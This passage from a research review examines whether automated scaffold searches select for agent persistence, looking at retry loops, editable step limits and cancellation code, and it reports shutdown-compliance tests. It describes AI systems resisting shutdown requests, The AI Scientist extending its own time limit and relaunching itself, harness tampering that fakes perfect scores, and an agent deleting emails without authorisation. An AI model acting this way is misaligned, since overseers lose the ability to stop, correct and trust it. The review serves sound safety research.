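| One attempt with the initial scaffold | 68.2 | 67.6 (one attempt) |
| Independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Each attempt learns from the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| AHE | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without tests, AHE did slightly worse than a single attempt with the initial scaffold. With tests, its success rate over five attempts was much higher than the single-attempt rate, but simple repetition did even better. A single attempt with AHE's improved scaffold solved only 69.7% of tasks, so most of AHE's apparent gain came from having several attempts at each task.

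The paper also reports that independent attempts scored 82.0%, against 69.7% for AHE. This overstates the gap, because the 82.0% relies on using the tests to pick the best of five attempts. On the fairer measure in the table, AHE is three points behind. Doubling the budget to ten attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 gave AHE no clear advantage either, and harness scaling scored marginally higher than repeated attempts when tests were available.

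Another possible advantage of search is that a good scaffold can be reused on new tasks without searching again. To test this, the researchers ran AHE on 45 tasks, used 10 more to select a scaffold and then tried it on the remaining 34. The old and new scaffolds both averaged 63.2%. With only 34 tasks, an improvement of a few points could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one.

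The HGM did better on new tasks. Its best agent solved 40.1% of the unseen tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent, both using GPT-5 mini. The two results don't contradict each other, because the HGM search used 8,000 evaluations while AHE ran five rounds on 45 tasks, and a long search may find reusable improvements where a short one finds only fixes for particular tasks. But the HGM result doesn't separate the effect of better design from the effect of extra work within each run.

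Where repetition does explain the gain, the location of the loop affects how much control the operator has over retries. An operator who runs a simple agent several times and chooses the best result can decide before each attempt whether to make it. A loop inside the scaffold can reach a similar score, but the agent's own code then controls whether it tries again.

### Games in which extra actions cost points

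Wang, Zhu and colleagues obtained a very different result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The score for each level is based on the square of the ratio of human actions to agent actions, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human gets a quarter of the credit. Persistence can still help an agent finish a level, but aimless attempts reduce the credit it gets.

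The researchers started with a strong existing scaffold and let the agent add memory notes, tools and other components to it while playing. The average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The limit was 2,000 actions per game both with and without the additions, so a higher limit cannot explain the gain.

In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra could not reliably compare the symbols on the screen. When it could only add memory notes, it kept trying combinations and had finished one of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it was allowed to write tools, it wrote a program to compare the symbols and finished all six levels in 256 actions. The program removed the need for trial and error, which helped far more here than letting the model continue.

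However, the budgets were equal only in game actions. Reasoning and inspecting the screen did not count, and agents that could write tools ran them well over a hundred times per game on average. These agents probably used more computation per action. The result therefore supports the view that designs economise on a resource when it counts towards the budget, while their use of uncounted resources can still grow.

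On another set of games, from the EdgeBench benchmark, the agent had 12 hours and kept its best score, so stopping early could not raise its score. Changing the scaffold still raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. The researchers note that the model revising the scaffold helped partly by breaking redundant loops. Even a score that rewards using all the available time can therefore favour giving up on a particular approach.

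### Selection, habit or instruction

A retry loop in the best agent doesn't prove that selection put it there. The model proposing changes may write such loops whatever the score rewards, since they are common in ordinary software. The researchers' instructions or starting code may also have suggested them. Selection may then have kept the loop, discarded alternatives or made no difference.

The DGM's two lineages offer some evidence of habit. In both, the first listed change introduces a limit of three attempts, although the searches used different benchmarks and different models to solve the tasks. Three is also a common default in hand-written software. If the search steadily favoured larger budgets, one might expect a later change to raise the limit to five or ten, but none on either winning lineage does.

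The starting code also made some of these changes easier. Zhang and colleagues show that the SWE-bench agent imported a function for choosing between patches before the first listed change, so the search did not entirely invent the selection step. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, who reused that initial agent, report that it also had functions for summarising and running a project's tests. The proposer only had to connect these parts to get an agent that makes several patches, tests them and selects one.

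The printed diagnosis prompts don't ask for retries, although the Polyglot prompt suggests considering changes to the tools or the workflow. But the SWE-bench prompt shows the diagnosing model only a failed task, never a successful run with wasted attempts, so the model has more reason to suggest another try than an earlier stop. The released code could contain other prompts, and anyone attributing the loops to selection would need to rule out their influence.

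An experiment could separate these explanations by removing the score's influence on the search, keeping the proposer, prompts and starting code the same, and comparing the resulting agents with those from a normal search. In the DGM, researchers could remove that influence by changing the steepness in the formula for choosing parents from 10 to zero. The search would then choose parents only by how many working children they already have.

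Researchers would need to count how often a change adds a retry loop, how often one removes it and how many agents inherit it, both in searches where the score matters and in searches where it doesn't. If loops were equally common in both, the proposer or its instructions would be the more likely cause. If loops spread further when the score mattered, selection would be contributing. Repeating the experiment with different prompts, and without the ready-made function for choosing patches, would help to show whether the loops come from the instructions or from the proposer's habits. Researchers would also need to count edits that shorten runs, or they could mistake a general growth in code for a preference for persistence.

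Testing this would take many independent searches, because agents from the same search share ancestors and so are not separate evidence. A cheaper first step would be to ask the same proposer for hundreds of changes to the initial agent and count the retry loops before scoring any of them. This would measure the combined effect of the proposer's habits and its instructions, and would avoid most of the benchmark runs.

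Some useful data already exist. One of the DGM's comparison searches always modified the latest working agent, regardless of its score, and another kept the initial agent as the proposer throughout. The published comparison reports that both scored lower than the full DGM. The code of the agents they produced could show whether retry loops appeared just as often. In the AHE experiments without tests, the researchers likewise took the final scaffold rather than the best-scoring one. Comparing its edits with those from the experiments with tests would be informative, although the proposer also saw different feedback in the two settings.

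### Moving a scaffold to another model

The loops remain when someone changes the model, whatever caused them. The DGM developed its best SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Zhang and colleagues then ran that agent with two other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the initial scaffold solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%.

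The large gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably not all due to repetition. With the initial scaffold, this newer model did no better than its predecessor, which suggests that something in the scaffold was limiting it, possibly the requirement to rewrite whole files. A model that could fix many of the bugs but struggled with the old editing tool would do much better with the new one, even with a single attempt.

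The Polyglot agent transferred to other models much less well. The search had developed it with o3-mini, where it more than doubled the initial score. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score rose only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Yet with both models, the code still allowed up to three attempts at every exercise. A team that adopts an evolved scaffold for a new model can therefore get its persistence and its costs without much of the improvement that justified them.

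## Step limits and timeouts that the search can edit

The DGM's retry loop allows three attempts by default, but this default is set in the agent's own code, so any later version of the agent could change it to ten. The agent cannot change the time limit on each execution in the same way, because the experimenters' program applies it from outside. Whether a search can weaken a limit therefore depends first on whether the limit is set in code that the search can edit.

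### Three places for a limit

The search can edit some limits, including the maximum number of steps, the retry count and the finish logic, the code that decides when a task is done. Other limits are in the runner, the program that starts the agent and can kill it, for example when a container (an isolated environment) has run for an hour. The evaluation can also contain limits, such as a maximum number of turns per task or a score of zero for late work.

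*PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, has limits in all three places. One of its agents, Hermes, stops after 50 iterations of its own loop or after 300 seconds. The task files add an outer limit of 25 turns, and a run that times out scores zero and is not retried. Hermes runs its whole loop inside a single step of the benchmark, so the 25-turn limit does not count the iterations within the loop. The timeout does restrict them. If iterations took more than six seconds on average, Hermes would run out of time before reaching 50, and raising its iteration limit to 500 would have no effect.

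Designers can also put one limit inside another. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a system that conducts research with human participants. Its coding agent sets its own timeout, but only up to a fixed ceiling. *CodeScientist* (2025), which automates computer experiments, allows 90 minutes for each round of debugging and six hours for all rounds together.

### Raising a step limit from 40 to 200

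In this example, which uses invented figures, a coding agent's scaffold ends every run after 40 steps, and a search can edit that limit. The agent solves 18 of 60 tasks, and another 15 runs reach the limit unfinished. The 45 runs that end on their own take 25 steps on average.

The proposer reads the log of one of the 15 unfinished runs. If the agent was still editing and testing at step 40, it seems to have run out of steps, and the natural fix is to raise the limit from 40 to 200. This changes one line and will not break the code.

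With the new limit, three of the 15 runs produce a correct patch at step 80. The other 12 continue to step 200 and fail. The score rises from 30% to 35%, while the total number of steps rises from 1,725 to 3,765. The edit adds 680 steps for each additional solved task, compared with an average of 96 steps per solved task before the edit.

A rule that keeps every improvement would accept this version. In the DGM's formula for choosing parents, the five-point gain would raise the agent's weight by about 53%. The search's budget may not count the extra work. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026) describes a scaffold search whose budget counts model sessions and task trials. A session is one complete run of a model in its role, however many turns it takes. A 200-step trial would use no more of that budget than a 40-step trial.

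A gain of five points on 60 tasks could easily be luck, but raising the limit from 40 to 200 steps is also unlikely to lower the score. It does not affect runs that would have ended before step 40. Apart from chance, the score can fall only if the extra steps spoil a patch that the scaffold would have submitted at the old limit, or if the model's context includes the limit and the model works less carefully when it has more steps. Lowering the limit back to 40 would lose the three new solutions. A strict acceptance rule would therefore tend to keep increases and reject decreases until extra steps solved no more tasks.

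A timeout in the runner could change this. Suppose each step takes 30 seconds and the runner kills the agent after 30 minutes. The agent cannot get past step 60, so the three solutions at step 80 never appear and a strict rule discards the edit. With a timeout of one hour, the three solutions arrive after 40 minutes and the edit still looks like an improvement, although the 12 hopeless runs now continue to step 120. The timeout limits the gain from raising the inner limit, but it does not keep the inner limit at 40.

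A penalty for steps, by contrast, makes the 12 hopeless runs count against the edit. The higher limit lengthens the average run from about 29 steps to 63. If the score lost more than about 0.15 percentage points for each step in that average, the edited version would score worse than the original. A shared time limit has a similar effect. In their experiment with the EdgeBench games, Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the agent 12 hours for both playing and revising its scaffold, and it stood idle during revisions, so time spent on one was not available for the other.

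Without a cost term, a shared clock or a tight enough outer limit, the scoring does not penalise raising the limit. The researchers could forbid changes to the limit, but then it would no longer be part of the design that the search can edit.

### The AI Scientist's longer time limit

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and two universities, generated ideas for machine-learning research, wrote and ran experiments, and wrote papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when some experiments exceeded the researchers' time limits, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the processes multiplied until someone intervened. Sakana AI's announcement listed both incidents as "bloopers" and described the system as modifying "its own code".

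*Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, an essay from the same year, treated the incidents as a harmless example of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as more computing time.

A commenter under the essay disagreed after reading the released code. The system repeatedly revises a file called experiment.py, as its instructions require, and a separate program runs that file. In the released version, the time limit is in the separate program, which the system apparently cannot edit. But Sakana AI's published screenshot, probably from an earlier version, shows a limit inside experiment.py. The released prompts do not mention the time limit. On this account, the system changed the limit in a file that the researchers had asked it to edit, and nothing indicated that the limit was protected.

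The commenter could not match the screenshot to the released logs, so this is a reconstruction, and the earlier code may have contained a warning. Later accounts leave the setup unclear. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a controlled sandbox with fixed time limits, which fits poorly with the "minimal direct sandboxing" in the original paper. If there was also a fixed limit outside the file, changing the one inside could not have extended the run past that outer limit.

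The objection seriously weakens the claim that the system broke a rule, but the edit is just as relevant to scaffold search, where the proposer also has permission to change the file. The AI Scientist's workflow returned both errors and timeouts to a coding assistant for repair, up to four times, and extending the time limit is an easy way to fix a timeout. Another commenter compared the edit to a junior engineer lengthening a timeout to get a failing test to pass. However, The AI Scientist was not searching for better scaffolds, so it did not select the edit based on a score. The case is evidence about what a model may propose, but whether a search kept such an edit would depend on how it scored and accepted candidates.

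### Guards against endless loops

Search designers already take precautions against agents that never finish. The DGM's prompt to o1 bans "while True" loops, but the parent agent writes the code. As Zhang and colleagues describe the procedure, the parent would learn of the ban only if o1 repeated it in its proposal. The rule for admitting a child to the archive doesn't check for such loops. The strict time limit on each execution is what ends them, and an agent that hangs on many tasks will also score badly.

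*SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026) names infinite loops as a risk of HarnessOpt, its method for editing scaffold code. A person must approve the changes to the initial scaffold, including its policy on loops. Later rounds run without approval, but the search may edit only files on an approved list. Each changed scaffold must compile and pass a five-task trial in a separate process before the full validation. If it fails, the system restores the previous version.

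These checks should catch a loop that hangs on most tasks. They are less likely to catch one that starts only after a rare tool error, and the paper describes no separate detector for loops. If such a loop affected 5% of tasks, a five-task trial would miss it about 77% of the time. The full validation would give it more chances to appear, but a large improvement on other tasks could outweigh a few failures.

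HarnessOpt also found a way to break loops. When a tool failed, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano often repeated the same reasoning, so the search added code that detects the repetition and retries with less reasoning effort. On a spreadsheet benchmark, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy rose from 66% with improved written instructions alone to 77% with an edited scaffold, though the second figure also reflects any other edits to the scaffold. A success-rate score can therefore favour ending a useless loop, but the new code does this by starting another attempt, so the agent is no more likely to give up.

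All these precautions guard against runs that hang. An edit that raises the step limit from 40 to 200 contains no endless loop, compiles, and would pass a five-task trial. HarnessOpt would reverse it only if accuracy did not improve enough.

### StarHarness and its editable finish logic

In *StarHarness*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) list finish logic among the parts their search may change. They adapted a general-purpose scaffold to three kinds of office and technical work. The search kept a change if it raised the average score on tasks hidden from the proposer. Where the share of passed checks was available, it could break ties, and cost was not a factor in either decision.

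Each change first had to turn one failed task, chosen by the proposer, into a success. The proposer could pass this test by raising the step limit if it chose a task on which the agent had run out of steps. The researchers banned hard-coded answers and access to hidden data, but their list of forbidden changes does not mention limits.

This looks like a setting in which runs should get longer. On all three benchmarks they got shorter, as the results for GPT-5.4 show.

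| Benchmark | Score before and after | Turns per task before and after | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench (finding the cause of system failures) | 40.0% to 75.0% | 25.2 to 22.1 | −17% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (IT service requests) | 23.3% to 43.7% | 18.1 to 9.9 | −53% |
| AutomationBench (finance tasks) | 57.1% to 83.2% | 16.4 to 12.0 | −29% |

The search accepted 21 changes. Most of those the paper describes repaired tools, spelled out unwritten rules of the software or moved repeated calculations into code. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the new scaffold also contained "finish contracts", aimed at work the agent had left incomplete. Runs on that benchmark became about half as long, although a rule of this kind would normally make an agent slower to finish. The runs probably got shorter because the repaired tools led to fewer failed calls. The researchers could not separate the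 effects of individual changes, so the effect of the finish contracts is unknown.

On ITBench, the new scaffold did worse on some tasks because the agent kept looking for earlier causes after it should have stopped. The average score doesn't show these losses because gains on other tasks outweighed them.

The results show that the step-limit example depends on why an agent fails, though they do not refute it. If failures come mainly from confusing tools, a search can gain far more by fixing the tools than by allowing more steps. AutomationBench also scored a task zero if the agent violated a guardrail, and the number of tasks with violations fell from 20 to 4 out of 100. Because violations lowered the score, the acceptance rule favoured reducing them without a separate safety test.

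*Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another search, which kept the step and time limits but changed what happens before a run reaches them. The evolved scaffold warns the model when either limit is near and asks for its best available patch. Earlier in the run, it holds back the first acceptable submission and asks the model to check function names against the project's code. This delay lengthens the run, while the warning helps the model submit something before the run ends.

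### Unwanted edits that later versions inherit

Published accounts of a few successful scaffolds cannot show how often searches make undesirable changes, but Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined whole runs in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*. They define harness tampering as edits that break a condition the search relies on, often raising measured performance without a matching gain in ability. Their opening example is an edit that overwrites the agent's recorded accuracy with a perfect score.

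Real changes have no reliable labels for rule-breaking, so the researchers first tested their auditors on planted edits. They took recorded changes from AFlow, the DGM and the later HyperAgents, which can also modify its search procedure. GPT-5.6 Sol inserted one to five pairs of edits into each change. The edits in a pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one broke a rule. The auditors, mostly language models, then had to find the edits that broke rules.

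The researchers audited real runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, which was much cheaper than the models with the highest detection rates. It had found 74.9% of the planted bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. The table shows its findings for the four scaffold searches.

| System | Findings per iteration | Iterations with at least one finding |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 1.12 | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | 0.94 | 73.6% |
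| DGM | 1.18 | 63.1% |
| AFlow | 0.18 | 18.3% |

These rates are less precise than they look. Luna's false-positive rate is per edit, and one iteration can contain many edits. If an iteration had ten harmless edits and Luna's errors were independent, it would flag at least one of them about 48% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the planted harmless edits closely resembled bad ones and ordinary edits usually don't. But systems that make larger changes give Luna more chances to raise a false alarm, which could explain part of the difference between AFlow and the others. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted bad edits, so the rates could also be too low. The researchers checked a sample of its predictions by hand, but the rates for real runs come from Luna alone.

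The audit also counted the findings that remained in the final best agents, which averaged 3.5 in the DGM and 5.2 in HyperAgents. Some of these dated from the first ten iterations of runs that lasted 80 to 100. In AFlow, whose runs were much shorter, the average was 0.3.

An edit can survive simply because it came with a useful one and no later change removed it, so survival does not mean that the search preferred these edits. The DGM's two published winning lineages contain five changes on average. At 1.18 findings per change, five changes would introduce about six findings, more than the 3.5 that remained. If the audit covered the same two runs, inheritance is enough to explain that number.

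The audit barely covers limits, because its seven categories concern the integrity of the evaluation, such as whether a measurement is valid, whether a record matches what happened and whether an agent stayed within its permissions. None of them covers whether a step limit or a cancel command still works. Raising an editable limit from 40 to 200 would normally not count as a violation in any category, since the search had permission to make the change.

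Researchers could extend the same method to stopping. They could plant edits that raise a limit or disable a cancel command, pair them with harmless edits to the same code, and measure how many of the planted edits an auditor finds. They could then apply that auditor to the released runs of the DGM and HyperAgents and count how often the search loosened, tightened or removed a limit.

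## How interruptions enter the score or are left out of it

Some benchmark runs reach their step limit, so changing the limit can affect the score. How an agent responds to a cancel command does not affect the score, because an ordinary benchmark run has no user to give one. The DGM's agents, for example, receive a single prompt with the location of the code, the problem and the project's testing method. An agent that no longer responds to cancellation would still pass the DGM's checks for entry to the archive.

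### Benchmarks without a user

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) observes that most benchmarks fix the objective at the start and run without user input. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) criticises benchmarks for long tasks on the same grounds. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) had to add stop requests to SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 to test shutdown on them.

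Some benchmarks send the agent messages during a run to keep it working. For PaperBench, in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers, Salle and colleagues used an established setup. Whenever the model writes a message without using a tool, the scaffold tells it to take the next step and that plenty of time is left. The setup exists because agents tend to stop too early, which is a reasonable concern when measuring research ability.

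A high score on undisturbed tasks is also weak evidence that an agent handles interruptions well. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) interrupted models mid-reasoning by cutting their time short or changing the information they had. Models that performed well without interruptions did not necessarily handle them well.

A search on such benchmarks therefore gives the same score to a scaffold with working cancellation code and to one without it. Selection neither favours nor penalises that code, but later edits can still break it. If 2% of changes break it and none repair it, the chance that it no longer works is about 10% after five changes (the average number in the DGM's two winning lineages) and 64% after fifty.

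Repairs are unlikely because the proposer usually works from the logs of failed tasks, and broken cancellation code causes no failures when nobody cancels. Developers of hand-written agents can also learn from bug reports, which a search guided only by benchmark scores does not receive. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model could not detect that a user had interrupted its previous work, so it might repeat actions such as opening a pull request. After the issue was reported, Graika, jif-oai and Traut added a hidden marker to the conversation and a test to catch the fault if it returned (*fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns*).

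### A retry loop that catches a cancellation

The following Python function shows how an edit can break cancellation by accident. It gives an agent up to three attempts and treats any exception, Python's signal that something has gone wrong, as a failed attempt.

```python
async def solve(task):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return await run_agent(task)
        except:
            reset_files(task)
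    return None
```

If the user cancels during the first attempt, Python raises an exception called CancelledError at the line that waits for the agent. The bare `except:` catches it, the function restores the original files, discarding the work so far, and the loop starts a second attempt. To end the run, the user would have to cancel three times, once in each attempt.

The result depends on how broad the handler is. A bare `except:` catches every exception, whereas `except Exception:` catches only those that belong to the class Exception. Python's asyncio documentation page *Exceptions* explains that CancelledError has been outside that class since version 3.8. Changing the line to `except Exception:` would therefore let the cancellation through on any current version of Python. According to the same page, code that catches a cancellation should raise it again in almost all situations.

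Before Python 3.8, even `except Exception:` caught cancellations, and the documentation warned that an overly broad handler could suppress one by accident. Xtreak removed the warning in 2019, in *bpo-37651*, to reflect the new rule. The accident is less likely today because a proposer that follows the usual Python style will write `except Exception:`, which no longer catches cancellations.

On most benchmarks, the two versions of the function would score the same. But a search could favour the bare `except:` if some part of the agent ends a failed attempt by calling `sys.exit()`. That call raises SystemExit, which is also outside the class Exception, so only the bare version would try again. It would solve more tasks, and the search would copy it into later designs along with its fault. If the benchmark instead enforced its time limit by cancelling the task with such an exception, the bare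 version would overrun and might lose points. A limit that kills the whole container would not reveal the difference.

A similar problem can occur when an agent pauses to ask for approval. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, implements such pauses by raising a special exception. Its developer, LangChain, tells programmers not to wrap the call that triggers the pause in a broad exception handler, because the handler would catch the exception before it reached the code that pauses the agent. If a proposer put a retry loop around that step, the program could treat a request for human approval as a failed attempt.

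### Subagents and commands that keep running

A scaffold may pass parts of a task to subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts. If they run as separate processes, cancelling the main agent does not necessarily stop them. The scaffold needs code that passes the cancellation on, and a proposer that adds parallel subagents to raise the score could omit this code. If the benchmark deletes the container after each run, any leftover processes end too, so the benchmark would not reveal the omission. None of the DGM's ten printed changes adds parallel subagents, so this problem is possible but unobserved.

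Something similar does happen with shell commands in hand-written agents. In the bug report *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of the code editor Cursor says that test runs started by an agent kept using the processor after they closed the editor.

Developers sometimes want commands to keep running after an interruption. In Codex, interrupting the agent used to end its background commands too, which surprised people who were using them to run a local server. *Preserve background terminals on interrupt and rename cleanup command to /stop*, by friel-openai, made the commands continue until the user ends them separately. Developers have to decide how much a stop request should cover, and a benchmark without interruptions gives a search no information about that choice.

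### Stop requests lost in a summary

Many scaffolds, such as the DGM's SWE-bench agent, summarise older messages when a conversation grows too long, a step known as compaction. The agent then sees an older instruction only if the summary repeats it. Compaction can therefore remove requests that remain in force while other work continues, such as "stop changing the payment code" or "delete nothing until I say so". It does not affect a plain "stop" that the agent obeys immediately.

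Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested an instruction of the second kind. They asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a message that prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

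The summary had lost the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the instruction survived. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the lost instruction explains much of the problem but probably not all of it. The experiment used one fairly small model, gpt-oss-120b, and the 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages, so they were not fully independent.

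Salle and colleagues tested stronger models and found that such losses may barely affect the score. They started compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, this made no measurable difference to performance on three long benchmarks, though the results on one were too noisy to support much of a conclusion. In ProgramBench, one of the other two, agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The prompt for writing the summaries explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93. These averages cover the same two models and the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

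The same researchers examined 44 real coding sessions between users and agents. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was building from the files on disk, but a restriction may exist only in the conversation.

A proposer could therefore replace a careful summary with one that drops restrictions, and the score might not change. Salle and colleagues measured what the summaries left out but did not test whether agents then broke the missing rules. In their ProgramBench runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction cannot explain why it started.

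### Three ways to score an interrupted run

Adding interruptions to a benchmark does not by itself favour agents that stop. Suppose a user tells the agent to stop in 10% of the scored runs. One design always stops when told to, and the other ignores the request and finishes. Both solve half the tasks they work on to the end. The table shows their scores under three rules.

| What earns credit in an interrupted run | Design that stops | Design that ignores the request |
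|---|---|---|
| Only solving the original task | 45% | 50% |
| Nothing, because the run is excluded | 50% | 50% |
| Only stopping | 55% | 45% |

If only a solved task earns credit, the design that stops gets nothing for the tenth of its runs that are interrupted and scores 0.9 × 50% = 45%. The other design ignores the interruptions and still scores 50%. Excluding interrupted runs removes the difference, so the search is no more likely to keep cancellation code than it would be without interruptions. If only stopping earns credit in interrupted runs, the design that stops gains the full 10 points for them and scores 55%, while the other scores 45% from its uninterrupted runs.

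Assuming both designs have the same number of working children, the DGM's formula for choosing parents would give the design that ignores users about 32% more weight if only solved tasks counted. If only stopping counted, it would give the design that stops about 65% more. On 60 tasks, though, chance would often hide the 5-point advantage for ignoring users.

A scoring rule can reward agents for ignoring a user's request to stop even if nobody chose it for that purpose. A coding benchmark usually runs its tests on whatever code the agent leaves behind, so a run that is stopped halfway will normally fail unless someone has written an exception for it. The same problem would arise if a company ran a search on records of real work and counted every cancelled session as a failure.

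If stopping earns only partial credit, selection can also change direction as agents improve. Suppose stopping earns 0.6 of a point, but solving the task against the user's wishes earns a full point. An agent that solves half its tasks averages 0.5 by carrying on, so it scores higher by stopping. Once later versions solve 80%, they average 0.8 by carrying on, and the search starts to favour ignoring the request under the same scoring rule.

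InterruptBench, a benchmark by Zou and colleagues, rewards agents for responding to a change of plan. It contains 165 web tasks in which, by default, a message arrives 60% of the way through the agent's original run. The message may add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail, and the agent succeeds only if the result matches the user's final request. The researchers also ran each task without the message but judged the result against the same final request, which shows how a scaffold would score if it never delivered the message.

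When the user added requirements, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 91 tasks (55%) if it received the message and 22 (13%) if it did not. When the user corrected a detail, most models scored close to zero without the message. The difference was smaller when the user withdrew a detail, since an agent that did not receive the message often succeeded anyway. A search on this benchmark should favour scaffolds that deliver messages promptly, especially corrections. But none of the messages is an instruction to stop altogether, so a scaffold could do well on the benchmark and still have broken cancellation code.

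### From retry code to ignored users

Zhang and colleagues, who created the DGM, warn that if benchmarks do not fully capture properties such as safety and robustness, "the self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations". They do not mention stop requests in this warning, and they report no evidence of harmful behaviour in the agents they produced.

"Amplify" is too strong a word when later edits break the cancellation code by chance, because the fault gives the agent no advantage. It fits better when the edit that breaks cancellation also raises the score, as a careless retry loop would. It also fits when the scoring rule gives credit for finishing after the user has told the agent to stop.

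The claim that retry loops will lead to agents that ignore users is still an inference. The DGM added retry loops, but the published accounts do not show that any of them catches a cancellation. Users would notice a problem only if such a loop remained in the code after later edits and any testing before release, and if their stop requests passed through that code rather than shutting down the process from outside.

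## How current agents respond when told to stop

Current models usually comply with a stop request that reaches them. How often they fail to comply depends on the model, the wording of the request and whether the model treats it as genuine.

### Stop requests inserted into recorded runs

For ShutdownMod, the largest of these tests, Biyani and colleagues inserted stop requests into the recorded histories of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from Terminal-Bench 2 and 50 real sessions between developers and coding agents. The real sessions come from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection in which users sometimes interrupt the agent themselves. In one case, a user asked for a change to a README file, the agent started running installation commands instead, and the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

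Each test cuts a recorded run at a randomly chosen point, adds one of six requests and records the model's next reply. One request is a plain instruction to stop. The other five cite an emergency halt by a human overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, or a token budget that is 95% used. The 63,000 tests combine seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six requests and ten cut points.

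The model can shut down, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. Before deciding, it can ask the test program to check the request's cryptographic signature, which shows whether the trusted operator sent it. A reply counts as non-compliant if the model postpones, refuses or carries on with the task. The table shows the percentage of non-compliant replies.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
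|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Qwen failed to comply about thirteen times as often on Terminal-Bench as on SWE-bench. The two tests also used different interfaces and scoring rules, so the tasks may not be the reason for the gap.

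The percentages leave out replies that contain neither a valid stop nor any further work, such as empty or badly formatted ones. These made up 2.4% of replies on SWE-bench, 6.0% on Terminal-Bench (20% for DeepSeek) and 1.9% on SWE-chat. The model may have meant to stop in some of these replies, but a scaffold waiting for a valid stop command would not have received one.

Only 17% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench used the commands for postponing or refusing, compared with 70.5% on SWE-chat. On the first two, most of the other non-compliant replies contained the next task command, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them.

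Whether agents were less likely to stop when they had almost finished depended on the dataset. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the run to 1.2% in the last. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% just past the halfway point and fell to 1.9% at the end, and on SWE-chat it barely changed.

These tests gave the models recorded histories instead of interrupting live agents. No task command the models proposed was executed, even in the SWE-chat sessions, which ran inside the coding agent Claude Code. A model's decision to terminate therefore doesn't show that a running agent would have shut down.

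The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The average scores were about 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Real deployment transcripts scored 0.81, so the SWE-chat tests looked about as realistic as actual use, at least to those two models.

### Unfinished work, suspicion and silence

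Another model sorted the non-compliant replies by their stated reason. The stated reason may not be why the model carried on. The table gives percentages of the labelled replies.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| The request is a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
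| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| Accepts the request but chooses "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

The first three rows are closest to persistence. Together they make up 31% of the labelled replies on SWE-bench, 28% on Terminal-Bench and 35% on SWE-chat, or about 0.2%, 1.0% and 0.5% of all replies. Silent continuation could add to these figures, since a model that gives no reason may also be trying to finish.

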